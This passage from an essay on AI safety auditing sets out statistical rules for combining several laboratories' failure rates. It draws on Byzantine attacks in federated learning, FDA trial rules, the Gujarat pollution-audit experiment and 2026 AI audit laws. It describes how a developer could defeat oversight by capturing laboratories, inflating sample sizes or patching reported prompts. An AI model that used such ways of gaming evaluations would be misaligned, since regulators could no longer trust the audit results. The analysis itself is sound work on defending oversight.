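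In addition to the cut-off, CCPR lets the institutes see each other's detailed uncertainty calculations and question any that look too small. The only revisions allowed at that stage are increases in the overall uncertainty. Normally, the institutes must also agree on any departure from the default method before they learn which institute obtained which result. An audit would benefit from both rules, especially the second.

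The power-moderated mean is a gentler alternative. *Determination of a reference value and its uncertainty through a power-moderated mean* proposes weights close to the usual ones when the results agree and more moderate ones when they appear inconsistent. This is reasonable for estimating a reference value, but in an audit it would invalidate the test because the weights would depend on the results.

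Limits from timekeeping and metrology apply to weights in an average, whereas the cap on influence share applies to squared weights of Z scores. Under square-root weights the two shares are the same, and C has 83% of both. Under the 50% cap, C's failure rate would still make up 69% of the average that the capped score implies, because C's Z score already reflects its small standard error. To lower that to 50%, the regulator would have to reduce C's squared weight to 100 and its influence share to 17%. The combined score would then be 3.00, and only 56% of the information would remain, less than under equal weights. A rule that no laboratory may have more than half the weight therefore has to specify whether it applies to weights in the average or to squared weights of Z scores.

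### Sample sizes that nobody can check

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one AI model together without sharing their data. Each client sends an update to a central server, which averages the updates, usually weighting each by the size of the client's dataset. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that the server cannot effectively check these sizes because the data are private. A malicious client can hold little data and claim a normal amount, or hold a normal amount and claim much more.

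The same lie would work in an audit. Suppose C ran 100 cases and found 5 failures, but reported 125 failures in 2,500. The false report would lower the combined score from the correct 3.00 to 1.34. Truncation limits the damage by treating any declared size above a ceiling as equal to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 500 cases, or with a 50% cap, the score would be 2.32. A regulator, unlike the server, can also ask a laboratory for its test logs.

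*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) helps with choosing the cap. Its method tolerates malicious clients only if they are a small share of the clients and hold a small share of the samples. The larger of these two shares measures the size of the attack. As it approaches one half, the error becomes worse with clients of unequal size than with equal ones. C is one of three laboratories but has 83% of the cases, so by this measure the audit has no protection against a dishonest C. A 50% cap only brings C down to the boundary, so keeping any one laboratory in a clear minority requires a lower cap, for instance 40%.

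The method also tolerates less deviation from large clients than from small ones, because a small client may be far from the others by chance, but a large one that is equally far away is probably malicious. By that reasoning, A's failure rate of 11% is weak evidence of bad testing, whereas the same rate at C would need an explanation.

Other methods ignore size. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) excludes a set number of clients and weights the rest equally, so with ten clients and two exclusions, each remaining client gets one eighth. A client therefore gains nothing by lying about its size. But the method needs more participants than most audits would have. With three laboratories and one exclusion, the combined score in the running example is 1.62 if the regulator excludes A and 3.57 if it excludes C, so the verdict depends on which laboratory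 the regulator suspects.

### The median of the laboratories' results

The median avoids the main weakness of a cap because it limits the effect of an extreme Z score as well as that of a large weight. With three laboratories, the median always lies between the results of any two, however extreme the third is. Adding the laboratory with 10,000 cases and a Z score of −4.59 to A and B could not lower the median below B's score of 2.29.

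The median needs its own threshold. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the median of three independent Z scores exceeds 1.10 about 5% of the time, so the regulator would reject compliance above that value. In the running example, the median is 2.29 (p = 0.0004).

That p-value is lower than those from any of the weights in the first table, but the median is a weak test on average. If the true failure rate were 6% at all three laboratories, the median would catch the model 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the 50% cap. The median does not account for C's result being much more precise than A's.

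At least three laboratories are needed, since the median of two is their average. But three give limited protection. If one of them always reported a very high failure rate, a model exactly at the limit would fail whenever either of the other two scored above 1.10, which happens 25% of the time. This false-alarm rate falls to 16% with five laboratories and 12% with nine. Two colluding laboratories can also set the median of three to any value, while doing so with five takes three colluding laboratories. Five is therefore a more sensible minimum, and more would be better.

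Whether the median is suitable also depends on how the results differ. CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013), guidance for comparisons of chemical measurements, distinguishes cases where all the results are more scattered than their uncertainties would explain from cases where most results agree and a few are outliers. The median is designed for the second case. The guidance also warns that an unusual value is not necessarily wrong, which matters when one laboratory may have found a real fault. Jack Stone of NIST compared the mean, the weighted mean and the median for this purpose and concluded that no method is best in all circumstances.

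The most serious objection to using the median in an audit is that small laboratories can easily outvote large ones. If three new laboratories each found one failure in 20 cases, the median of their results and those of A and B would be 0. Those 60 cases would be enough to clear the model, whereas equal weights would require eight such laboratories. Weighting the median by the number of cases would prevent this, but then any laboratory with more than half of the cases would determine the result by itself, as C would in the running example. A regulator that wants to use the median therefore needs at least five laboratories of roughly similar size, with a minimum number of cases for each.

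## Whether one laboratory's pass can cancel another's failure

Any weighted sum lets good results offset bad ones. If laboratory C in the running example had found 89 failures in its 2,500 cases (3.6%) instead of 125, the combined score with square-root weights would be −1.68, despite failure rates of 11% at A and 7.5% at B. That score is low enough to prove compliance even if the developer bore the burden of proof. A 50% cap on C's influence would still allow this, but only if C found 63 failures or fewer.

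### When offsetting is right

If a model fails equally often wherever it is tested, differences between laboratories' results are due to chance, and letting passes offset failures removes them. Suppose twenty laboratories each run 100 cases on a model with a true failure rate of 4%. Each has a 1.9% chance of finding the at least 9 failures it needs to reject compliance, so there is a 32% chance that at least one will. If only one does, the other nineteen results are good evidence that it had bad luck, and a regulator should let them offset its result.

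They are not evidence about something they didn't test. Suppose A's 100 prompts all use a new method of attack, which works 30% of the time, and the model fails on 4% of everything else:

| Laboratory | Cases | Failures | Z score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 11.47 |
| B | 400 | 16 | −0.92 |
| C | 2,500 | 100 | −2.29 |

A compliant model would almost never produce laboratory A's result by chance, yet the combined score with square-root weights is −0.34. Laboratories B and C never tried the attack, and their good results on other prompts cancelled A's finding. Even with a 50% cap, the score is 1.42, so the model is still judged compliant.

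Whether this is a mistake depends on what the rule limits. The pooled failure rate is 4.9%. If the rule concerns average use, and the attack makes up about 3% of real use, as it does of the cases, the score is correct. If the rule is meant to protect people from deliberate misuse, the average is irrelevant, because an attacker who knows the method will use it every time.

### What other rules test

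Other combination rules handle a single bad result differently. Fisher's method multiplies the sum of the logarithms of the p-values by −2 and compares the result with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom per laboratory. The smallest-p rule uses only the lowest p-value, usually with a Bonferroni correction that multiplies it by the number of laboratories. Pearson's method applies Fisher's method to one minus each p-value.

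The table gives p-values for the running example and for the variant in which C finds 100 failures. In the last row each laboratory tests at 0.05, and one rejection is enough to fail the model.

| Rule | C finds 125 failures | C finds 100 failures | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, square-root weights | 0.09 | 0.77 | The average rate over all cases is above 5% |
| Fisher's method | 0.001 | 0.002 | At least one laboratory's rate is above 5% |
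| Smallest p-value, times three | 0.009 | 0.009 | At least one laboratory's rate, here A's, is above 5% |
| Pearson's method | 0.035 | 0.83 | At least one laboratory's rate is above 5% |
| Every laboratory must pass | A and B reject | A and B reject | At least one laboratory's rate is above 5% |

C's better result reverses the conclusion from Pearson's method, barely affects Fisher's and does not affect the smallest-p rule. This is consistent with Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, who found that Fisher's method and the smallest-p rule are more sensitive to the smallest p-value and Pearson's is most sensitive to the largest. Stouffer's method is a compromise between these two tendencies.

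Heard and Rubin-Delanchy also cite a 1954 result by Allan Birnbaum that any rule whose result rises and falls with the p-values is the best against some alternative. Stouffer's rule is best when every Z score has shifted by the same amount, and Fisher's suits p-values concentrated very close to zero. The smallest-p rule is best only under an odd pattern of dependence between the tests, which they find very difficult to justify in practice.

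That judgement seems too harsh for audits, where the smallest-p rule has the practical advantage of showing which laboratory's result signalled the failure. The rule also does well when a fault is concentrated in one laboratory's cases. If the model's true failure rate is 10% on A's cases and 5% on the others, the smallest-p rule catches the fault 56% of the time and the weighted sum only 11%. If the rate is 6% everywhere, the weighted sum does better, catching it 79% of the time compared with 64% for the smallest-p rule.

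More testing would not make the rules agree. Pawel, Roos and Held (2025), in *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, work out what each rule estimates when two trials have different true effects and both become very large. The estimate from the weighted sum converges to a weighted average of the two effects. Estimates from Fisher's method and the smallest-p rule converge to the more extreme effect, while those from Pearson's method and the rule requiring both trials to succeed converge to the less extreme one. They conclude that any of these rules may be appropriate, depending on what the analyst wants to estimate.

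"Extreme" here means furthest from the null hypothesis, so the strict rules become lenient if the burden of proof moves to the developer. With A's and B's results unchanged, compliance would then count as proved if C found 93 failures or fewer under Fisher's method, 101 or fewer under the smallest-p rule, and 89 or fewer under the weighted sum. The smallest-p rule would establish only that the failure rate is below 5% at one laboratory, which is no reason to clear the model. When the developer bears the burden of proof, only a rule that every laboratory must separately prove compliance prevents C from outweighing the others.

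### The two-trials rule for drugs

Drug regulators have long used such a rule. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies for at least two good studies showing that a drug works, "each convincing on its own". In practice this has usually meant two trials with one-sided p-values of at most 0.025. A useless drug would pass both with a probability of 0.025², or 1 in 1,600.

Held (2023) points out in *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* that this figure covers only the case where the drug has no effect in either trial. A rule can also wrongly approve the drug when the effect is real in one trial and absent in the other. The two-trials rule then approves the drug at most 2.5% of the time, because the trial without an effect still has to succeed by chance. Stouffer's method, Fisher's method and the smallest-p rule have no useful limit on this error rate, since a very strong result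 in one trial can make up for a weak result in the other.

The two-trials rule passes a drug with two p-values of 0.024 but fails one with p-values of 0.026 and 0.001, although the second pair is stronger evidence overall. Fisher's method, set to the same false positive rate of 1 in 1,600, has a worse flaw, because it approves a drug with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.5 but rejects one with two p-values of 0.01.

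Held (2020), in *The harmonic mean χ² test to substantiate scientific findings*, proposes a test that gives the right answer in all four cases. Its statistic is n²/Σ(1/Z²), where n is the number of trials. A Z score near zero makes 1/Z² very large, so one unconvincing trial keeps the statistic small however strong the others are. To pass with two trials, both p-values must be no higher than 0.065, and with three the limit is 0.17. The test also requires every trial to favour the drug.

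Held tried the new test on five trials of carvedilol, a heart-failure drug, only two of which were significant at 0.025. It supported approval, as did Fisher's and Stouffer's tests. Held then doubled the p-value of the largest trial from 0.128 to 0.256, a change that many scientists would consider unimportant because neither value is significant. After the change, the new test no longer supported approval, but Fisher's and Stouffer's still did.

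In the 2023 paper, Held tentatively recommends Eugene Edgington's simpler rule, which adds up the p-values. Two trials succeed if their p-values total at most 0.035, so a strong trial can make up for a slightly weak one but not for a failed one. The FDA has in effect allowed something similar. Held cites a review of 210 new drugs the agency approved between 2018 and 2021. It approved 21 of them despite a missed main goal in a pivotal trial, most often because the trial had met another main goal.

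The FDA is moving away from two trials as the default. The law has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, and many recent drugs reached the market that way, according to BioPharma Dive. In February 2026, the agency's then commissioner, Marty Makary, and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial would become the norm. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. In September 2026, European regulators argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

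FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out the new approach. It is not yet for implementation, and the legal standard has not changed. In *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), Arnold & Porter reads the draft as making the former exception the default, which might require FDA to justify any demand for a second trial.

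But the draft doesn't endorse offsetting. A single trial needs either a highly persuasive result or strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials in a closely related disease. If a company runs several trials, all of them count, and a sound trial that finds no effect or even harm could call the others into question unless there is "a clear and compelling explanation for the differences". An audit could adopt that principle whatever formula it uses. If A found 30 failures in 100 cases and C found a 4% failure rate, someone would have to explain the difference before the regulator relied on the combined result.

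### What one captured laboratory can achieve

Suppose the developer has to prove compliance, the model is exactly at the limit, and two laboratories of equal size test it. One laboratory is honest and the other is captured, meaning that it reports whatever the developer wants. The honest laboratory is like a trial with no effect, and the captured one is like a trial with a real effect, except that it made the effect up.

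Held's simulations give the chance of approval, assuming that a trial succeeds 90% of the time when the drug has a real effect in it. The figures for the weighted sum and Fisher's method are calculated here on the same assumptions. If the drug has no effect in either trial, every rule in the table has a 1 in 1,600 chance of approving it.

| Rule | Chance of a pass | Upper limit, however strong the other result |
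|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Edgington's sum of p-values | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Held's harmonic mean test | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 17% | 100% |
| Fisher's method | 36% | 100% |

The last column matters more for an audit because a captured laboratory can choose what to report. The strongest result it can report is zero failures, so its size limits how far it can shift the combined result. If it reports no failures in 400 cases, its Z score is −4.59, which is just too weak to outweigh 30 failures in 400 at laboratory B. If the other laboratory is honest and tests a model exactly at the limit, the same report would make the combined result pass about 98% of the time at the usual 0.05 threshold. If each laboratory had to prove compliance separately, the model would pass less than 5% of the time.

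Majority rules protect less than they seem to. Held examines a rule that requires two of three trials to succeed, each at a threshold of 0.0145. When the drug has a real effect in two trials with 90% power and no effect in the third, the rule approves it 46.8% of the time. Requiring all three trials to succeed at a looser threshold of 0.085 reduces this to 6.9%. Under a majority rule, two captured laboratories out of three could therefore clear a model whatever the third found.

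The protection from requiring every laboratory to agree also depends on capture being uncommon. In Clinical Supply Leader's column, a pivotal trial has a 4% chance of being spoiled, so two independent trials have only a 0.16% chance of both being spoiled. That calculation is right for independent accidents such as power cuts and broken freezers. It would understate the risk for audits if one developer selected and paid both laboratories, since whatever captured the first could capture the second.

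### The price of a veto

If a model must pass at every laboratory, any one of them can veto it. When honest laboratories each presume compliance and test at the 0.05 level, a model exactly at the limit fails 5% of the time with one laboratory, 14% with three and 40% with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

The standard remedy is to control the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false rejection. Robertson and Jaki (2025), in *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule*, call the Bonferroni procedure perhaps the most common way to do this. With ten laboratories, each would test at 0.005. A laboratory with 100 cases would then need 11 failures instead of 9 to reject compliance, and its chance of catching a model with a true failure rate of 8% would fall from about 40% to 18%. The corrected veto is therefore weaker than the weighted sum for a fault that every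 laboratory can see. At least one of the ten would catch that model 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the weighted sum on the same 1,000 cases.

If the developer has to prove compliance, a veto mainly harms good models. A model with a true failure rate of 4% would pass at a laboratory of C's size about 78% of the time. It would pass at three out of three such laboratories 47% of the time, and at ten out of ten only 8%. If three laboratories pooled their cases into one test, the model would pass more than 99% of the time.

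A veto also gives developers more reason to keep strict laboratories out. Suppose a strict laboratory's grading adds two percentage points to the failure rate of a model whose true rate is 4%. With 100 cases, that laboratory has a 15% chance of rejecting the model, compared with 1.9% for one that grades correctly. Under square-root weights its result would hardly matter beside C's, but under a veto it can fail the model by itself. Even the developer of a compliant model therefore has a reason to exclude it and to prefer few laboratories to many, and the developer of a bad model has a stronger reason to do both.

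### A score for the average and a follow-up for serious failures

The two aims conflict only if one number has to serve both. A regulator could instead use the combined score to judge whether the average failure rate is too high, and ask a second laboratory to try to reproduce any serious failure. If the second laboratory reproduced the failure, the developer would have to fix the fault or restrict the model, however good the combined score was.

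Drug approval similarly separates whether a drug works from whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Under the FDA draft, evidence that a drug works is necessary but not sufficient for approval, and the agency judges the balance of benefits and risks separately. A trial large enough to prove effectiveness may be too small or too short to establish safety.

Requiring a second laboratory to reproduce a failure before it counts as a veto removes most of the false alarms. Suppose the second laboratory runs 50 fresh cases of the kind that caused the first one to reject compliance, and confirms the fault if at least 6 fail. At a true failure rate of 5%, this happens 3.8% of the time. With ten laboratories, the chance that any of them raises a false alarm and the second laboratory confirms it is about 2%, compared with 40% without confirmation. To keep the total false-alarm rate of the veto and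 the combined test at 5%, the regulator could test the combined score at 0.03 instead of 0.05. In the running example, that would reduce the power to detect a true rate of 6% from 79% to 72%, a modest loss for preserving A's finding.

The follow-up would almost certainly confirm an attack that works 30% of the time, but it would confirm an 11% failure rate, like A's in the running example, less than half the time. Confirming a smaller excess takes more cases. With 400, the second laboratory would nearly always confirm the 11% rate.

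When the first laboratory reports several faults, the second has to divide its error allowance among them. Robertson and Jaki recommend using the first study's results to decide the shares. In their example, an eye drop trial with four comparisons, the two strongest would receive 53% and 47% of the allowance and the other two nothing. With a threshold of 0.05, the second trial would test the strongest comparison at about 0.027, instead of the 0.0125 it would get from an equal split. The first study's results can safely set the shares because the second trial's data are new. But a fault with no share cannot be confirmed, so a regulator might prefer to guarantee each serious fault a minimum share.

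A harm so severe that the rule forbids it altogether needs a different test, because its average rate doesn't matter. The second laboratory only has to reproduce the harmful response. If a prompt produces it one time in ten, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. The regulator has to define such harms before testing starts, or the parties will argue about every failure.

A second laboratory's failure to reproduce a fault is hard to interpret. The FDA prefers two trials with different designs to two identical ones, because an unnoticed flaw is less likely to affect both. For an audit, this suggests giving the second laboratory its own prompts and graders. But if it then finds nothing, the first laboratory may have been wrong, or the second may have lacked the skill to carry out the attack. The regulator should therefore let the first laboratory demonstrate its method on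 the same version of the model before dismissing the finding. The developer must not change that version in the meantime, because a patch for the reported prompts could make a real fault look like a false alarm.

A follow-up also can't reveal a problem that no laboratory looked for. If the developer had kept A out of the audit, neither part of the rule would have detected the attack that worked 30% of the time, and B and C would have cleared the model with a combined score of −2.47.

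## Who decides which laboratories test, and how many cases they run

A formula for combining results doesn't account for how the laboratories and their numbers of cases were chosen. A developer who controls both can influence the verdict before anyone applies the formula. This suggests that how laboratories are chosen and paid, and how many cases they run, matter more than how their results are weighted. The best evidence on the effects of such control comes from an experiment on pollution audits.

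### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, audit teams had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

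In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

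Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
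| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though readings still bunched just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

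About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The estimate depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the pollution limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

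Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show what random assignment would achieve alone. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, for instance, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the sampling. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence for that component, but the comparison was not randomised. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

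Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the package in January 2015, including random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. The research centre J-PAL explains in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them.

Similar bunching would be a warning sign in AI audits. Laboratory C's failure rate of exactly 5% means little by itself, but a regulator should be suspicious if audits of many models kept finding rates just under the limit.

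### Selection compared with the formula

The Gujarat experiment shows that how auditors are selected and paid matters. It doesn't show that this matters more than the formula for combining results, because each plant had only one auditor. We can calculate how the two effects compare.

Suppose ten laboratories are able to test a model, and its true failure rate averages 7% across them, two points over the limit. Each laboratory has its own prompts and graders, so the rates vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Three of the ten test the model, on 100, 400 and 2,500 cases. The table shows the average combined score:

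| Who decides | Equal weights | Square-root weights | Weights equal to number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator draws three laboratories at random | 4.24 | 5.03 | 4.85 |
| Developer picks the three most lenient | 1.98 | 2.35 | 2.27 |
| Developer also gives the most lenient laboratory the most cases | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

Changing the formula moves the average score by at most 0.8. Letting the developer pick the laboratories lowers the average by 2.3 to 2.7, and letting the developer also decide how many cases each one runs lowers it by 2.7 to 3.6. In the last row, the average falls below the threshold of 1.645 under every formula, although the model is well over the limit.

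The gain from picking laboratories, however, is proportional to how much they differ. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points instead of 1, the gain would be about 0.8 under square-root weights, no more than the effect of the formula. A standard deviation of 1 point is close to the spread that remained between the three institutes that tested Llama 3.1 after they corrected their methods, but that figure comes from a single exercise.

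The developer would also have to know which laboratories were lenient. Duflo and colleagues argue that the old system in Gujarat gave auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. They add that auditors have more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy in a concentrated market, but that recent American history shows this incentive is not enough without oversight. AI auditing resembles a concentrated market for now.

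Averages also understate how much the formula can matter in a single audit, such as the running example, where the choice of formula alone determines the verdict. But a formula fixed in advance will help the developer in some audits and hurt it in others, while a developer who picks the laboratories can expect to gain every time.

### Measures that would make sample-size weights safe

The most direct protection is for the regulator, or another body independent of the developer, to set each laboratory's number of cases before testing starts. The developer then can't dilute a bad result with a large, easy test or keep a strict laboratory's sample small, and nobody can adjust the sample sizes to fit early results.

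If the regulator makes the sizes equal, all three formulas give the same score, so there is no dispute about weights. Equal sizes also give more information from the same total number of cases when laboratories differ. With a between-laboratory standard deviation of 2 points, 1,000 cases at each of A, B and C would carry as much information as 318 fully independent cases, compared with 259 if the laboratories ran 100, 400 and 2,500. But A would have to run ten times as many cases, which may be impossible if its cases are long attempts by experts to break the model's safeguards. The regulator would then have a good reason to accept unequal sizes.

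Random assignment stops a developer from choosing lenient laboratories, but it needs a large pool. Suppose two laboratories would report whatever the developer wanted. If the regulator draws three laboratories from a pool of five, there is a 90% chance of drawing at least one of those two and a 30% chance of drawing both. With a pool of twenty, those chances fall to 28% and 2%. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Far fewer organisations can audit AI rigorously, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. A random draw could also assign a biological weapons test to a laboratory with no biologists, so the regulator would need a separate pool for each speciality, which would make each pool smaller still.

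Assigning laboratories to developers does little good if the developer can still negotiate the fee. Paying laboratories from a central pool, financed by a levy on developers, would remove that leverage, but the payment method affects how many cases they run. Paying for each response would reward laboratories for padding their tests with near-copies of one prompt, and a flat fee with no required number of cases would reward them for running too few. A fixed fee for a stated number of independent prompts avoids both problems, provided it covers the cost of the work, as the 45,000-rupee audit fee in Gujarat was meant to do.

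Even laboratories that the regulator selects and pays depend on the developer for access. Equal terms, such as the same model version, rate limits and testing period, would prevent the developer from handicapping a strict laboratory, but the rules also need to set a minimum so that the developer cannot give every laboratory too little access. Developers would have more outsiders to supervise and more confidential information at risk. They might reasonably object to giving a laboratory with weak security the same access as one with strong security. A security standard for joining the pool would meet that objection but would exclude some small laboratories.

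The remedy for selective reporting is a public register of all audits, recorded when they start so that a developer can't wait for the result before deciding whether to register. If the developer has to prove compliance and has commissioned ten audits, a regulator who knew about all of them could divide the 0.05 threshold by ten. That would lower the chance that a model exactly at the limit passes at least one audit from 40% to about 5%. C would then have to find 96 or fewer failures, instead of 107 or fewer, for its result alone to prove compliance. It would be better to require all ten results and combine them. Developers would object that entries could reveal unreleased models, but the regulator could keep those entries sealed until release. The register cannot cover rehearsals in which the developer runs similar tests on its own computers.

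None of these measures shows whether a laboratory tests and grades properly. To check this, the regulator could give every laboratory the same hidden cases, made up of stored responses to grade and prompts to run.

The common set can be small if the regulator chooses difficult cases. If half of 100 responses are failures, a grader who misses one failure in five would make about ten errors, all in the developer's favour. It would take about 1,000 ordinary responses, with a failure rate of 5%, to reveal as many errors. The common cases should not count towards the combined score, because they are harder than ordinary ones and the laboratories' results on them are not independent. Running 100 extra cases would double A's workload but add only 4% to C's.

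Keeping the prompts hidden is harder, since the developer's servers receive them all. If identical prompts arrived from three laboratories, the developer could identify the checks from its logs. The laboratories could send them at about the same time, and the regulator could use each set only once, but the regulator would then have to pay for new prompts for every audit. Stored responses avoid this problem because laboratories can grade them without contacting the developer.

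Back-checks like Gujarat's don't require a common set. Suppose C recorded 125 failures because its grader missed one in five of the real ones. The responses it passed would then include 31 more failures. Regrading a random 20% of its transcripts would uncover about six of them, and the chance of finding none is about 0.1%. Correcting C's count would raise the combined score under square-root weights from 1.34 to 3.94. Any bonus for accuracy should depend on regrading the same responses, not on agreement between laboratories' failure rates, because A would otherwise lose money for finding a fault that B and C had missed.

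The cheapest measure is for laboratories to disclose their ties to each other, including common owners, shared prompts and shared AI judges. A regulator who knows about these ties can put affiliated laboratories under one cap and correct for correlated errors. Ownership is easy to verify, but a laboratory might not know that its supplier has sold the same prompts to another laboratory. Disclosure has an effect only if the regulator then adjusts the weights or the standard errors.

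A regulator that can afford only some of these measures should probably start with assignment and case numbers, since the table shows how much a developer can gain from controlling them. Back-checks would come next, because the Gujarat researchers doubted that assignment and pay would work without them.

### Coordinating before testing or pooling afterwards

If a body other than the developer sets the number of cases, it could also coordinate which cases each laboratory runs. De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, compare this with pooling the results afterwards. Several agents query the same model, and each can make the same number of queries. Each agent studies a different attribute, such as gender or race, and estimates the gap in favourable decisions between two groups defined by that attribute. The agents can work alone, share their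 queries and answers afterwards, or agree beforehand on how to sample the population.

Sharing usually made the estimates more accurate than working alone, in theory and on three real datasets. Coordinating beforehand helped less than one might expect, and with many agents it sometimes made the estimates less accurate than sharing without coordinating.

The sampling formulas suggest why. One way to coordinate is to divide the population into every combination of attributes and give each combination the same number of queries. Two attributes produce four combinations, and ten produce 1,024. Suppose each attribute splits the population 30 to 70, independently of the others, and answers vary equally within every combination. For a total of N queries and a variance of σ² per answer, pooled random samples estimate each gap with a variance of 4.76σ²/N. With m attributes, the coordinated plan has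 a variance of

4 × 1.16^(m − 1) × σ²/N

The plan is slightly better than random sampling for one or two attributes, but worse for three or more. With ten attributes, its variance is about three times that of random sampling, because most of its queries go to rare combinations that hardly affect the averages.

These agents work for one auditor and measure different things, whereas the laboratories in an audit are independent and test one model against one limit. The lesson about over-coordination still seems to apply. If all the laboratories draw random cases from the same population, adding up their counts uses all the information, so a joint sampling plan would add little. Coordination is more useful for agreeing on what counts as a failure and making sure that some laboratory covers each type of misuse. Sharing prompts would make the laboratories' errors more alike.

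A more recent proposal, *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), divides the work between the auditor and the developer. The auditor draws fresh cases, the developer runs and scores them, and the auditor repeats only a few. To understate the failure rate by one percentage point, a developer has to falsify at least 1% of the results. If it did so in a test of 3,000 cases, an auditor who repeated 300 at random would catch at least one false result about 96% of the time. The number of evaluations the auditor needs to detect an error of size g grows in proportion to 1/g, compared with 1/g² for an auditor working without the developer's help.

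This could let a laboratory as small as B check a test as large as C's, so budgets would no longer determine sample sizes. But the auditor still needs all 3,000 fresh prompts, and several laboratories that checked the same 3,000 results would not provide independent evidence about the failure rate. Grading is a bigger obstacle, because the protocol for graders who disagree works only if the error to be detected is more than twice the average disagreement between the auditor's scores and the developer's. To catch an error of one percentage point, the auditor and developer must disagree on fewer than 0.5% of cases. In the institutes' third joint exercise, AI judges and human annotators disagreed far more often than that. For now, the method suits tests with clear right answers better than judgements about harm.

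### AI audits in late 2026

In most current AI audits, the developer chooses the auditor. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Assessors can choose their own methods for some kinds of test. According to the report, their results are difficult to compare because technical standards are lacking. This is a problem for any formula that combines them.

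To make auditors more independent, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Auditors would choose their own metrics and could widen the scope if problems emerged. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This body could run the register and the random draw, but oversight alone may not be enough. Duflo and colleagues point out that the 2002 law that created the American board did not make rotation of auditors compulsory, and they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors'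 incentives.

State laws leave most of these choices to developers. In Illinois, developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire their own auditors for the yearly audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit examines whether a company has followed its own published safety framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so the developer also influences the standard it has to meet.

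New York's original bill contained a similar audit requirement, but the legislature dropped it. Large developers will instead have to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's 2025 law on frontier models doesn't require audits either. The state's September 2026 laws on independent verification set up a registry of auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. This registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but revealing an unfavourable result that a developer had kept quiet would require a register of the audits themselves. The Assure Act, a further proposal described in Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026), has not become law.

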